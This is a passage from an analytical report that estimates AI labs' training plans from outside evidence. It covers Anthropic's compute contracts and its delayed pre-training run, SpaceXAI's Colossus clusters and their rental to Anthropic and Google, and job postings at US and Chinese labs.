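| Computing bill | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Used to serve customers | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Left for training | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Revenue | 90 | 150 | 210 |
| Profit | −10 | 50 | 110 |

The lab has the same contracts in all three columns, but it has more than twice as much computing for training when demand is weak as when demand is strong. If Amodei's model is right, an outsider can learn little from the contracts about how much a lab will train, and would learn more from whether its sales beat expectations.

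The share spent on serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. Under the model, it should have risen, because demand was far stronger than expected in the first half of 2026. One reason it fell is that each dollar spent on serving customers brought in $6.84, up from $1.14 a year earlier. Anthropic also rationed what it sold. The Indian Express reports that the company limited free use and raised some prices because it lacked computing power, and according to the prospectus, customer demand has consistently exceeded the available compute.

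When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter, Anthropic could have moved more of its own computing to those customers. It instead bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost considerably more than capacity under its long contracts. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that this was the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million.

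So Anthropic apparently valued its own training, research and internal use at more than the extra cost of short-term chips. Part of the reason may be practical, since a lab can't easily stop a long training run for a few hours of high customer demand. But the purchase is hard to explain if Anthropic wanted computing only to serve customers.

Serving customers still explains much of the computing Anthropic has committed to buy, especially in the later years. The commitments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. If half of that went to serving customers, it would support annual revenue of $174 billion at Amodei's ratio, about two and a half times the third quarter's annualized revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending,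 and points out that growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic could not responsibly have signed these contracts if it expected only to train bigger models without selling much more.

### A planned run, or fear of a shortage?

Anthropic's orders don't look much like the single large cluster that would suggest a planned training run. The company has ordered four families of chips from at least eight suppliers. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic wanted large sites at first, then began to consider 200-megawatt sites, and is now open to sites as small as 50 megawatts. A 50-megawatt site would be less than 2% of its 2026 capacity.

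Small sites suit inference, because answering a customer's question takes relatively few chips. They also suit experiments, and perhaps the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts at problems. They are a poor choice for a very large pre-training run, but Anthropic could be using its biggest sites for that and the small ones for everything else. The small sites are therefore only weak evidence that it isn't planning such a run.

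Anthropic's use of several kinds of chips and several suppliers is more consistent with fear of a shortage. Anthropic told investors that the future growth of advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA. Some suppliers are also funding part of the expansion, as with OpenAI. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia pledged to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*.

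There is little sign that Anthropic was buying capacity to keep it from its rivals. Erik Bernhardsson, whose company Modal sells computing power, said "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity," but this describes the effect of its orders, not the motive. There is also no sign that Anthropic had idle chips, since it was paying extra for more.

Amodei's remarks are the most direct public evidence of how confident Anthropic is in its training methods. He told Patel in February that pre-training and reinforcement learning, together with what a model learns from the text in its input, might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He said that handling much longer inputs was an engineering problem, not a research problem. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job, but he thought it might not be needed.

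The head of a lab that was mostly scaling would talk this way, but so would one who wanted to reassure investors. The remarks therefore deserve only modest weight.

An outsider shouldn't expect a lab to spend nearly all its computing on training, even if the lab trusts its training recipe. Amodei pointed out that raising training's share of a $100 billion budget from 50% to 70% would make the model only 1.4 times larger. He thought the lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

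The prospectus also describes a plan that could use almost any amount of computing. Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts closely, summarizes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using its models to develop their successors. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

A lab that automates its research needs chips to run the AI researchers and more chips for the experiments they design. It could use an enormous cluster this way while still searching for its next training method. A large order is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of scaling than it was when people did all the research.

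The contracts suggest that Anthropic expects far more customers, fears a computing shortage, and wants a lot of computing for its own models. Anthropic did have a large training run planned, but outsiders learned this from its announcements.

### A delayed training run

Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next frontier model in November 2026. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, to January, so that the company could improve its security and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

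The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new base model. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic said the delay was to strengthen protection against theft of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property. This may be the same delay, but neither account confirms it.

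At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on computing every six weeks, and it would have owed much of that with or without the training run. OpenAI's pause in September raised the same problem for outsiders, but a delay is even harder to spot at Anthropic because training and customers share one pool of chips. If Anthropic postpones a run, it can give the chips to customers who have been waiting for them, so the delay might appear in the accounts as unusually high sales.

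The security explanation for the delay is more credible in a prospectus than it would be in an ordinary press statement, because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. Someone who noticed the delay could easily have thought that Anthropic was waiting for hardware, since SpaceXAI was due to finish delivering its chips in December and training was to start in January. A sceptic might suspect that the training recipe wasn't ready. There is no public evidence for either of these explanations.

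The delay also affected staffing. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and it was now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic still intended to do the delayed run, but an outsider who saw only that people were leaving the pre-training team might have concluded that it was losing interest in larger models.

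### Could outsiders have foreseen the Mythos models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 November 2026. It offers Mythos only to vetted organizations. A year earlier, outsiders could see that the company was about to get much more computing power.

In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, which would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online by the end of 2026. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the expansion would help Anthropic meet "exponentially growing demand" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*). In November, the company announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas and New York, giving growing demand and "keeping our research at the frontier" as its reasons (The Independent, *Anthropic announces $50B investment in new US data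 centers*).

At Amodei's prices, a gigawatt costs $2.5 to $3.75 billion for three months, at least two and a half times the $500 million to $1 billion estimated for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An outsider in late 2025 could therefore have worked out that Anthropic would soon be able to afford a larger training run than any then known. But the contracts did not make a larger model much more likely, because most people already expected Anthropic to release one within a year, and it would have wanted the same chips to keep up with demand from its customers.

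Earlier versions of Fable were already on sale by September 2026, so Anthropic must have trained them before much of the capacity due by the end of that year arrived. If it ordered the chips for those models 12 to 18 months ahead, it did so in early 2025 or before. The autumn 2025 contracts probably have more to do with the models of 2027.

Josh You forecast that no lab, including Anthropic, would do a pre-training run of 10^27 operations before 2027. Outsiders don't know how much computing went into the Mythos models, so they can't tell whether Anthropic has already proved him wrong. If it hasn't, the postponed run could be the first to pass that mark, in 2027.

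Anthropic's announcement of the delay is a better basis for a forecast than any of its contracts. If pre-training starts in January 2027 and takes 90 to 165 days, as GPT-4.5's is thought to have, it will end between April and mid-July. Post-training and safety tests follow, so a release before spring would suggest that the new model came from a different run.

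## SpaceXAI: clusters built for training and then rented to rivals

Anthropic rents a large part of its computing from a competitor. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, built two clusters near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, to train its Grok models. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and the lab is now called SpaceXAI. In May it began renting out the clusters' chips. Outsiders had already watched the buildings go up, and SpaceX then had to disclose its big customers because it was about to sell shares to the public.

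### How the clusters grew

In 2024 xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Colossus 1 opened that September with five times as many chips from the same Nvidia generation, Hopper. Later additions were mostly Blackwell chips, including the GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

| Date | Chips added | Total in H100-equivalents |
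|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 Hopper, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 100,000 Hopper, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| By the end of 2025 | 30,000 Blackwell, Colossus 1; 110,000 GB200, Colossus 2 | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 Blackwell, Colossus 2 | 832,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Further chips, Colossus 2 | About 1.4 million |

Musk presented the first cluster as a sign that xAI meant to compete with the leading labs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. On 21 April 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* still described xAI as expanding from 200,000 chips to 555,000, with a target of a million, to train its latest models. Fifteen days later, Anthropic announced that it was renting Colossus 1.

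The spending was consistent with this account. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its prospectus, reports AI capital expenditure of $463 million in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. R&D expenses in the AI business, which includes the social network X, rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion in 2025, and SpaceX linked the increase to computing for Grok.

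xAI also built unusually fast. It started the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days, inside an old factory, and the first part of Colossus 2 in 91 days. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. A lab that can build in three months gives outsiders little warning. But its buildings should also be a better guide to its current plans, because it didn't have to commit to them years earlier.

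### From megawatts to chips

Outsiders usually start with a site's power when estimating how many chips it holds. They can estimate that power from satellite pictures of the site's cooling equipment or from permits for generators and grid connections.

SpaceX started both Colossus sites almost entirely on power it generated there, so someone who checked only the grid connection would have badly underestimated them. The prospectus also disclosed spending on gas turbines, which The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* took as a sign of more data-center disputes to come. Turbines give an upper limit on the number of chips, since a site can have more power than it uses. SpaceX, for example, had about 1.0 gigawatt of computing at the two sites and additional power capacity.

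The conversion from power to computing is

H100-equivalents = site power ÷ PUE ÷ power per chip × H100-equivalents per chip

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment draws. Epoch AI uses values from 1.1 to 1.7. The power per chip includes the chip's share of server and network power, and is 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200.

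Colossus 1 is a good test because its chips are known. Tom's Hardware reports that it has 300 megawatts of computing capacity. If that figure already excludes cooling, the formula doesn't need PUE, and the answer depends on which chips the outsider assumes the cluster contains.

| Assumed chips | Average watts per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100 | 1,453 | 206,000 | 206,000 |
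| All GB200 | 2,090 | 144,000 | 363,000 |
| The actual mix, 20 Hopper to 3 Blackwell | 1,536 | 195,000 | 234,000 |

Based on company statements, Epoch AI counts 230,000 chips, or 276,000 H100-equivalents. Even with the right mix of chips, the calculation comes out 15% too low, probably because 300 megawatts is a rounded figure (other reports give "more than 300"). Assuming the wrong chip would cause a larger error. If the 300 megawatts covered the whole site at a PUE of 1.3, every result in the table would fall by 23%.

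Satellite pictures were more useful for dating the expansion. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, but Epoch AI found no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch's satellite-based model suggested that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January.

SpaceX calculates its power figure by multiplying the number of installed chips by the power each one can draw. The company warns that the result doesn't represent actual power consumption or how heavily the chips are used.

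### What the layout of a site can reveal

In a large training run, many chips work on one model and have to exchange results after every step, so training needs a much faster network than inference does. If a company puts 100,000 chips on one fast network, someone probably intends to train a large model there. SpaceX called its Memphis-area complex a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", where "coherent" means that the chips can work together as one machine.

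An observer in late 2025 could reasonably have forecast that xAI was about to train one of the largest models yet. The first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, slightly more Blackwell chips than OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Astra. In 100 days at 25% utilisation, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, roughly the same as the estimate for Astra's run. The forecast would have been at least partly right, since SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and expected later models to have several trillion parameters.

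It's harder to say whether xAI already trusted its training recipe. Grok 5 was still in training on 1 June 2026, about eight months after the first chips at Colossus 2 started up, and the newest released model was Grok 4.3. xAI could have spent those months on one long run or on experiments followed by a later start, and the building would have looked the same in both cases.

The observer would have been wrong about Colossus 1, which looked just as much like a training site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Mixed chips can slow training because a step can't finish until the slowest chip has done its share. If an H100 and a GB200 get equal work, the GB200 could spend about 60% of its time waiting. Engineers can give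 the faster chips more work, but this complicates the run.

None of this would be visible from above. Totals in H100-equivalents don't show it either, because they compare chips only by their peak number of low-precision operations, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. Two sites with the same total can therefore differ a lot in how well they suit training.

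The Bloomberg report also casts some doubt on SpaceX's description. Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1.0 gigawatt in March, so a coherent cluster of that size would have needed the connection between them, which was reportedly having problems.

### The tenants

SpaceX signed three large rental agreements in May and June 2026.

| Customer | Monthly fee | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion, less in the first two months | May 2026 to May 2029 | About 325,000 |
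| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | About 110,000 |
| Reflection AI, a young model developer | $150 million | Through 2029 | Not reported |

The first reports described the Anthropic deal as a lease of Colossus 1. The prospectus of 20 May mentioned capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, but the passage quoted by Willison (2026) didn't give the number of chips. The amended version of 1 June put it at 325,000. Since Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips, some 95,000 of Anthropic's chips must have been at Colossus 2, the newer site where SpaceX was training Grok 5.

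Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to raise its customers' usage limits, according to Tom's Hardware. So a cluster that xAI built for training went largely to inference for another company's model.

Google's deal is stranger, because Google probably owns more AI computing than anyone else. Google called the rental "bridge capacity" to meet rising demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, The Next Web reports. SpaceX didn't identify the site, according to crypto.news. Anthropic already had all of Colossus 1, so Google's chips would most likely come from Colossus 2, which Musk had earlier suggested keeping for xAI.

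Google pays about $11.50 per chip-hour, while Anthropic pays about $5.30. The chips Google rents are presumably all Blackwells, and its fee also covers processors and memory. But $11.50 is nearly three times the $4.08 market rent for a Blackwell that spring, so Google seems to have needed the chips badly.

The contract's headline value was about $30 billion, but Google may be bound to pay for only about six months, or $5.5 billion, because either side can give 90 days' notice after December 2026 (capefearadvisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, 2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) adds that Google could leave if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September.

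Reflection's contract is worth $6.3 billion. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, notes that it puts Nvidia on both sides of the trade.

### Owning chips and using them

Because SpaceX rents out some of its chips, an outsider can count them correctly and still be wrong about how many are available for Grok. Epoch AI puts SpaceX's fleet at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and subtracts Colossus 1, which leaves about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. If Anthropic's other 95,000 chips are GB200s, they account for another 240,000 H100-equivalents. Google's 110,000 chips would account for about 280,000 more from October. That leaves roughly 600,000, not counting new chips. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027, so the shortfall might not last long.

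Epoch AI estimated how much computing five developers used for research, training and inference combined in December 2025, before the rentals began. Each estimate has an interval meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 2.5 |
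| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.3 |

Epoch AI's methodology page gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The range is narrow either way because SpaceX disclosed so much about two sites that only xAI used. The main uncertainty is whether part of the second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running. Epoch AI gives that a one-in-three chance.

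OpenAI rents nearly all its computing, but it disclosed using about 1.9 gigawatts. The estimate for Anthropic relies mostly on an OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or a late burst of growth could explain the difference. Data centers provide a partial check on Anthropic's total. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Amazon reportedly built the campus for Anthropic, so most or all of that capacity probably counts toward Anthropic's total.

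The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs because each shares its parent company's chips with other units. Epoch AI's calculation for Google starts with 4.98 million H100-equivalents owned, of which it assumes 69% were up and running, or 3.42 million. Google has disclosed that about half its machine-learning computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of that half and 57% of the other. DeepMind's share of the whole is then

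0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

which comes to about 1.58 million. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%, and that alone moves the answer from 1.1 to 2.3 million. No amount of satellite imagery would narrow this down, because DeepMind and a paying cloud customer can use chips in the same building.

Meta has the same problem with the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab got about half of the company's working chips, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls the guess "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending included things other than AI.

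In December 2025, SpaceXAI probably had the least computing power of the five. Five months later it was renting chips to Anthropic, which already had about twice as much.

### Why SpaceX rented out its chips

A lab may rent out chips that would otherwise sit idle between training runs. But SpaceX was training Grok 5 when it signed with Anthropic, and the agreement's three-year term is long for a gap between runs. The main evidence for this explanation is that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors that the arrangement let it take capacity back for its own projects if needed. The explanation fits a shorter deal better. Bavto (2026) reports that SpaceX signed another $6.7 billion of rentals in the summer, covering only six months from October.

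The technical trouble at Colossus 1 is a good reason to rent out that site, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also got chips at Colossus 2, or where SpaceX expected to find 110,000 more for Google.

Weak demand for Grok would explain more. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* suggests that Grok alone couldn't justify the cost of Colossus 1. SpaceX's figures show that monthly users of Grok's features rose from 89 million to 117 million in the first quarter of 2026. Paying subscribers to Grok's own plans doubled to 1.9 million, though the later subscriber count includes a new, more limited plan. Despite this growth, demand was probably still small for a company with more than a million H100-equivalents, especially when customers elsewhere were waiting for chips.

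Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, compares the company to a property trust that earns its income from rent. He thinks three explanations are probably all true: SpaceX wanted better accounts before its share sale, computing was in short supply, and the company was unusually good at building data centers. The timing helped SpaceX, which signed with Google a week before it expected its shares to start trading, in a sale it hoped would raise about $75 billion.

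Later results support the idea that renting became a business in its own right. New rental contracts brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bavto. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* puts the AI division's total revenue that quarter at $2.6 billion and its loss at $1.26 billion, about half the previous quarter's loss. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rentals made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue by November. By then, Musk was sidelining projects such as Grok's image and video generator and had warned engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired. When a chip can be rented out for $5 or more an hour, using it for an experiment means giving up that income.

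But SpaceX may also have been raising money for later training runs. According to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, it spent $15.8 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the second quarter. That was about ten times what the new rentals earned. From October, the three contracts in the table would bring in about $7 billion a quarter, enough to cover a little under half of that spending. The accounts don't show whether the new chips are for Grok or for more tenants.

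SpaceX was still working on its own models. In April it obtained an option to buy Cursor, which makes a coding tool, for $60 billion in shares, and told investors that Cursor's data would improve Grok's training. It later bought the company.

SpaceX most likely added a rental business while it kept training Grok, and expanded it because tenants were paying so much. It rented Anthropic more chips as its next large run approached, when it should have been taking chips back if it had only been renting them out between runs. Anthropic expected its monthly bill to reach about $3.1 billion in December. That same month Musk was trying to rent chips elsewhere to free Colossus 2 for training.

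## Job postings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese labs

A job posting at least describes the work, whereas nobody looking at Colossus 1 from outside could tell whether its chips would train Grok or run Claude for customers. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles on the careers pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, sorted them by type, and compared some of the shares with a year earlier. Go-to-market roles (sales, marketing and helping customers adopt a product) had grown fast.

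| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical help for customers adopting AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Technical help for customers adopting AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson give no research share for the year before, so their study doesn't show that the share fell or that sales was crowding out research. They also don't publish the rules they used to sort the roles, and the shares depend heavily on those rules.

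An undated newsletter article, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, put go-to-market at about 40% of openings at both companies and found only 7 research postings at OpenAI. Its author had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyze the careers pages. Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply about 50 research openings at OpenAI. They counted 21 chip-design roles, or 3% of its openings, which implies roughly 700 openings in total, and research made up 7% of them. Some of the difference may come from hiring between the two dates, but some surely comes from how the postings were categorized. The newsletter's author calls DeepMind the only lab with hardware roles, but also predicts a hardware device from OpenAI because it was hiring camera engineers.

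DeepMind is hard to compare with the other labs. In the newsletter article's count, 36% of its openings are in research and only 6% are in go-to-market, because Google's own sales staff sell DeepMind's Gemini models. If go-to-market roles are excluded at every lab, research makes up about 38% of openings at DeepMind, 17% at Anthropic and 10% at OpenAI. DeepMind's share is still more than twice Anthropic's, but it comes from a different count than the other two.

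### What each kind of role suggests

The third column is a judgement about which labs would be more likely to post such roles. The examples come from Denain and Hutcheson.

| Kind of role | Examples, March 2026 | More likely at a lab that is |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center engineers and lawyers | Anthropic: several, including 3 lawyers | Adding capacity, for scaling or anything else |
| Chip designers | OpenAI: 21 | Expecting to run its models on a huge scale |
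| Builders of practice environments | Anthropic: two teams | Scaling reinforcement learning |
| Researchers on new training methods | OpenAI: Synthetic RL team | Searching |
| Human-data staff | xAI: 27 | Scaling post-training with human examples and ratings |
| Sales and customer adoption | 31% of Anthropic's openings, 28% of OpenAI's | Selling a product, so no help either way |

A simple tally of "reinforcement learning jobs" would group together three teams whose work seems to differ. Anthropic's Environment Scaling team builds practice tasks and manages the outside companies that supply more of them. A lab needs suppliers once it knows roughly what it wants and needs a lot of it, so this is about the closest thing to a scaling job in the study. Anthropic's Universes team builds long, realistic settings for training agents, which could be part of either scaling or searching. OpenAI's Synthetic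 RL team wanted researchers to develop training methods using self-play (a model learning by competing with itself), simulators and artificial feedback, which sounds much more like searching.

Even the Environment Scaling team is modest evidence, because Sutskever had heard that every lab has people who only make such tasks. If, to use invented numbers, a lab that is scaling had a 90% chance of posting these roles and a lab that is searching had a 70% chance, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3. A sudden jump in the number of these roles at one lab would be more informative than their presence alone.

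Anthropic's data-center roles included lawyers to negotiate contracts for sites and a mechanical engineer to direct outside firms' cooling designs. In February it had also hired Tim Hughes, who had spent years building data centers at Meta and Stack Infrastructure, to secure land and power, according to CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*. This hiring showed that Anthropic wanted more capacity, which its prospectus later confirmed. But like the contracts, it doesn't reveal what the capacity is for, since a cooling engineer does the same job whatever the chips are computing. Postings for engineers who can keep one enormous training job running across a whole cluster would be better evidence of scaling.

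OpenAI's chip designers are probably working more on running models for customers than on training them. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly explores custom chip manufacturing with Samsung* describes OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, as an inference chip. Such a chip might also help with reinforcement learning, but the simpler explanation is that OpenAI wants to reduce the cost of serving customers.

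xAI's 27 human-data roles look like a big difference from the other labs, which had no dedicated roles for human labelers. But those labs use human labeling at scale too. They tend to outsource it or keep the hiring less visible. So the 27 roles show how xAI preferred to get its data, and an outsider who took them as a sign that xAI relied on human data more than its rivals could easily be wrong.

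Openings for people who test models point slightly toward scaling, since a lab about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run wants to know early if something is going wrong. But a lab that is still searching also needs tests, to tell its good ideas from its bad ones. Broad research posts are better evidence of searching, though a "research engineer" at a scaling lab may spend the whole year on trial runs of an already trusted method, so the description of the work matters more than the job title.

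### Chinese startups and platform companies

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) repeated the exercise that June for six Chinese companies in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. They concluded that startups concentrate on language models and products based on them, while the large platform companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, pursue a wider range of research. Their appendix shows which of eight areas, including coding, robotics and wearable devices, each company was hiring for.

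| Company | Areas with a posting, out of eight |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 |
| Moonshot | 3 |
| MiniMax | 4 |
| Z.ai | 6 |
| ByteDance | 7 |
| Alibaba | 8 |

Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern very well, because it is a startup but its spread is closer to ByteDance's than to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also had only 47 postings, which gave it fewer chances to appear in any area. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter version of the study that a company may already have a team in an area where it has no postings.

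Hiring in many areas doesn't mean a company is searching for a new training recipe. One of Alibaba's roles was for an in-car voice assistant, which could run on a model the company already has. The closest thing to such a search in the Chinese postings is probably X-Lab, a new unit at Z.ai that explores unfamiliar areas such as new model architectures. X-Lab had two robotics openings. But a company could easily run a unit like that while putting most of its computing into scaling.

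The postings reveal more about chips. ByteDance wanted someone to speed up inference using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so it was evidently still using Nvidia chips for that. In another posting, it favored applicants who had worked with Ascend and Cambricon chips, which are Chinese. Z.ai said in a posting that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but the model has only 16 billion parameters and is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Adapting an existing training method to different chips takes a lot of engineering, so a lab might post jobs like these without changing the method.

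Some of the startups also seemed to be preparing their own data centers. DeepSeek advertised an operations job in Inner Mongolia, Moonshot wanted people to procure both cloud computing and data centers, and a MiniMax posting mentioned "company-level self-built data centers". Yet MiniMax reported no significant capital commitments the same month. Perhaps it posted the job before the spending began, the project was small, or it planned to put its own machines in someone else's building.

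Job postings match company accounts quite well where outsiders can compare the two. Most of Z.ai's go-to-market openings were for selling to businesses, and in 2025 it got 73.7% of its revenue from running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax's were mostly in marketing, and it got about 70% of its revenue from consumer products. MiniMax also had openings in San Francisco, London, Tokyo and many other cities, and earned 73% of its revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. But these comparisons only cover how the companies sell, which the accounts had already disclosed, and nobody has published a comparable check for how they train.

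### How a falling share can hide a rising number

Suppose a lab has 200 openings, 30 of them in research, and a year later has 600, 48 of them in research. The lab is trying to fill 60% more research posts than before, but research has fallen from 15% of its openings to 8%. Someone who looked only at the percentages would wrongly think the lab was losing interest in research.

The number of openings in a category rises if total openings grow by a larger factor than the category's old share divided by its new share. In the example, the ratio of shares is 15 ÷ 8, or about 1.9, and total openings tripled, so the number of openings in the category rose.

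The same rule applies to Denain and Hutcheson's figures. Roles outside go-to-market fell from 83% to 69% of Anthropic's openings, so their number rose if total openings grew by more than about 20%. Anthropic very probably passed that threshold, because its staff tripled in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. For OpenAI, the threshold is 14%.

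Anthropic's staff numbers show the effect more directly. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the company's workforce over a year. Their share fell because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If the workforce tripled over the same year, the number of technical employees rose to about 2.75 times what it had been (3 × 56 ÷ 61).

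Percentages are still useful for comparing a lab's hiring priorities at a given moment. The number of research posts is more useful for judging whether a lab is still searching, and the best measure would be the number of people it hires for them.

### From a posting to a hire

Some postings lead to no hire. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, estimated that up to 21% of job ads may be for "ghost jobs", which have no vacancy now or in the near future. The estimate is based on 269,347 English-language interview reviews on Glassdoor, which covers companies worldwide. Ng had ChatGPT label whether some of the reviews indicated a ghost job, then trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest.

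This method is rather indirect, because people who interview see a slow or vague process but not what the employer intends. One review that Ng offers as a likely ghost job describes a company that took three months to call back and asked no questions about competence, which could just be bad management. Shibu (2025) reports a higher figure, nearly one in three, in *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired*, but the analysis comes from a company that sells help with résumés. An article from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, quotes the objection that a posting without a hire needn't be fake. The job may be hard to fill or meant for an internal candidate, or someone may have forgotten to take the advertisement down.

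Ng found ghost jobs to be more common in specialized industries and larger firms, so the big AI labs may well post some. These postings still provide some evidence of training plans, since a lab that permanently advertises for reinforcement learning engineers to keep a list of candidates ready presumably does want such engineers. But the date of such a posting is weak evidence of when the lab plans to hire them.

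The number of hires per posting affects the estimate more than ghost postings do. If a fifth of OpenAI's roughly 49 research openings were ghost postings, about 39 would be real. Each of those could lead to one hire or to ten, so OpenAI might hire anywhere from a few dozen to a few hundred researchers. Labs also recruit senior people privately, so a count of postings misses them.

A lab could post misleading job ads for very little money. Ng mentions an employer who paid a recruitment site $400 a month for three listings when she needed only one hire, so the other two cost her nothing extra. Signing a take-or-pay contract as a bluff would be far more expensive. There is no public evidence that any AI lab has advertised for work it wasn't doing. Labs seem more likely to leave details out, but vague postings attract the wrong applicants, so ByteDance had to name CUDA if it wanted people who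 knew it.

### How well postings have predicted events

In *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues found that a firm's performance tends to improve after it posts more jobs. The relationship is stronger when the firm is probably hiring to grow than when it is replacing people who left. This supports the idea that a surge in sales postings reflects an expected rise in sales, as certainly happened at Anthropic in 2026. The study didn't test whether postings predict new products or investment, and training runs are even further from what it measured.

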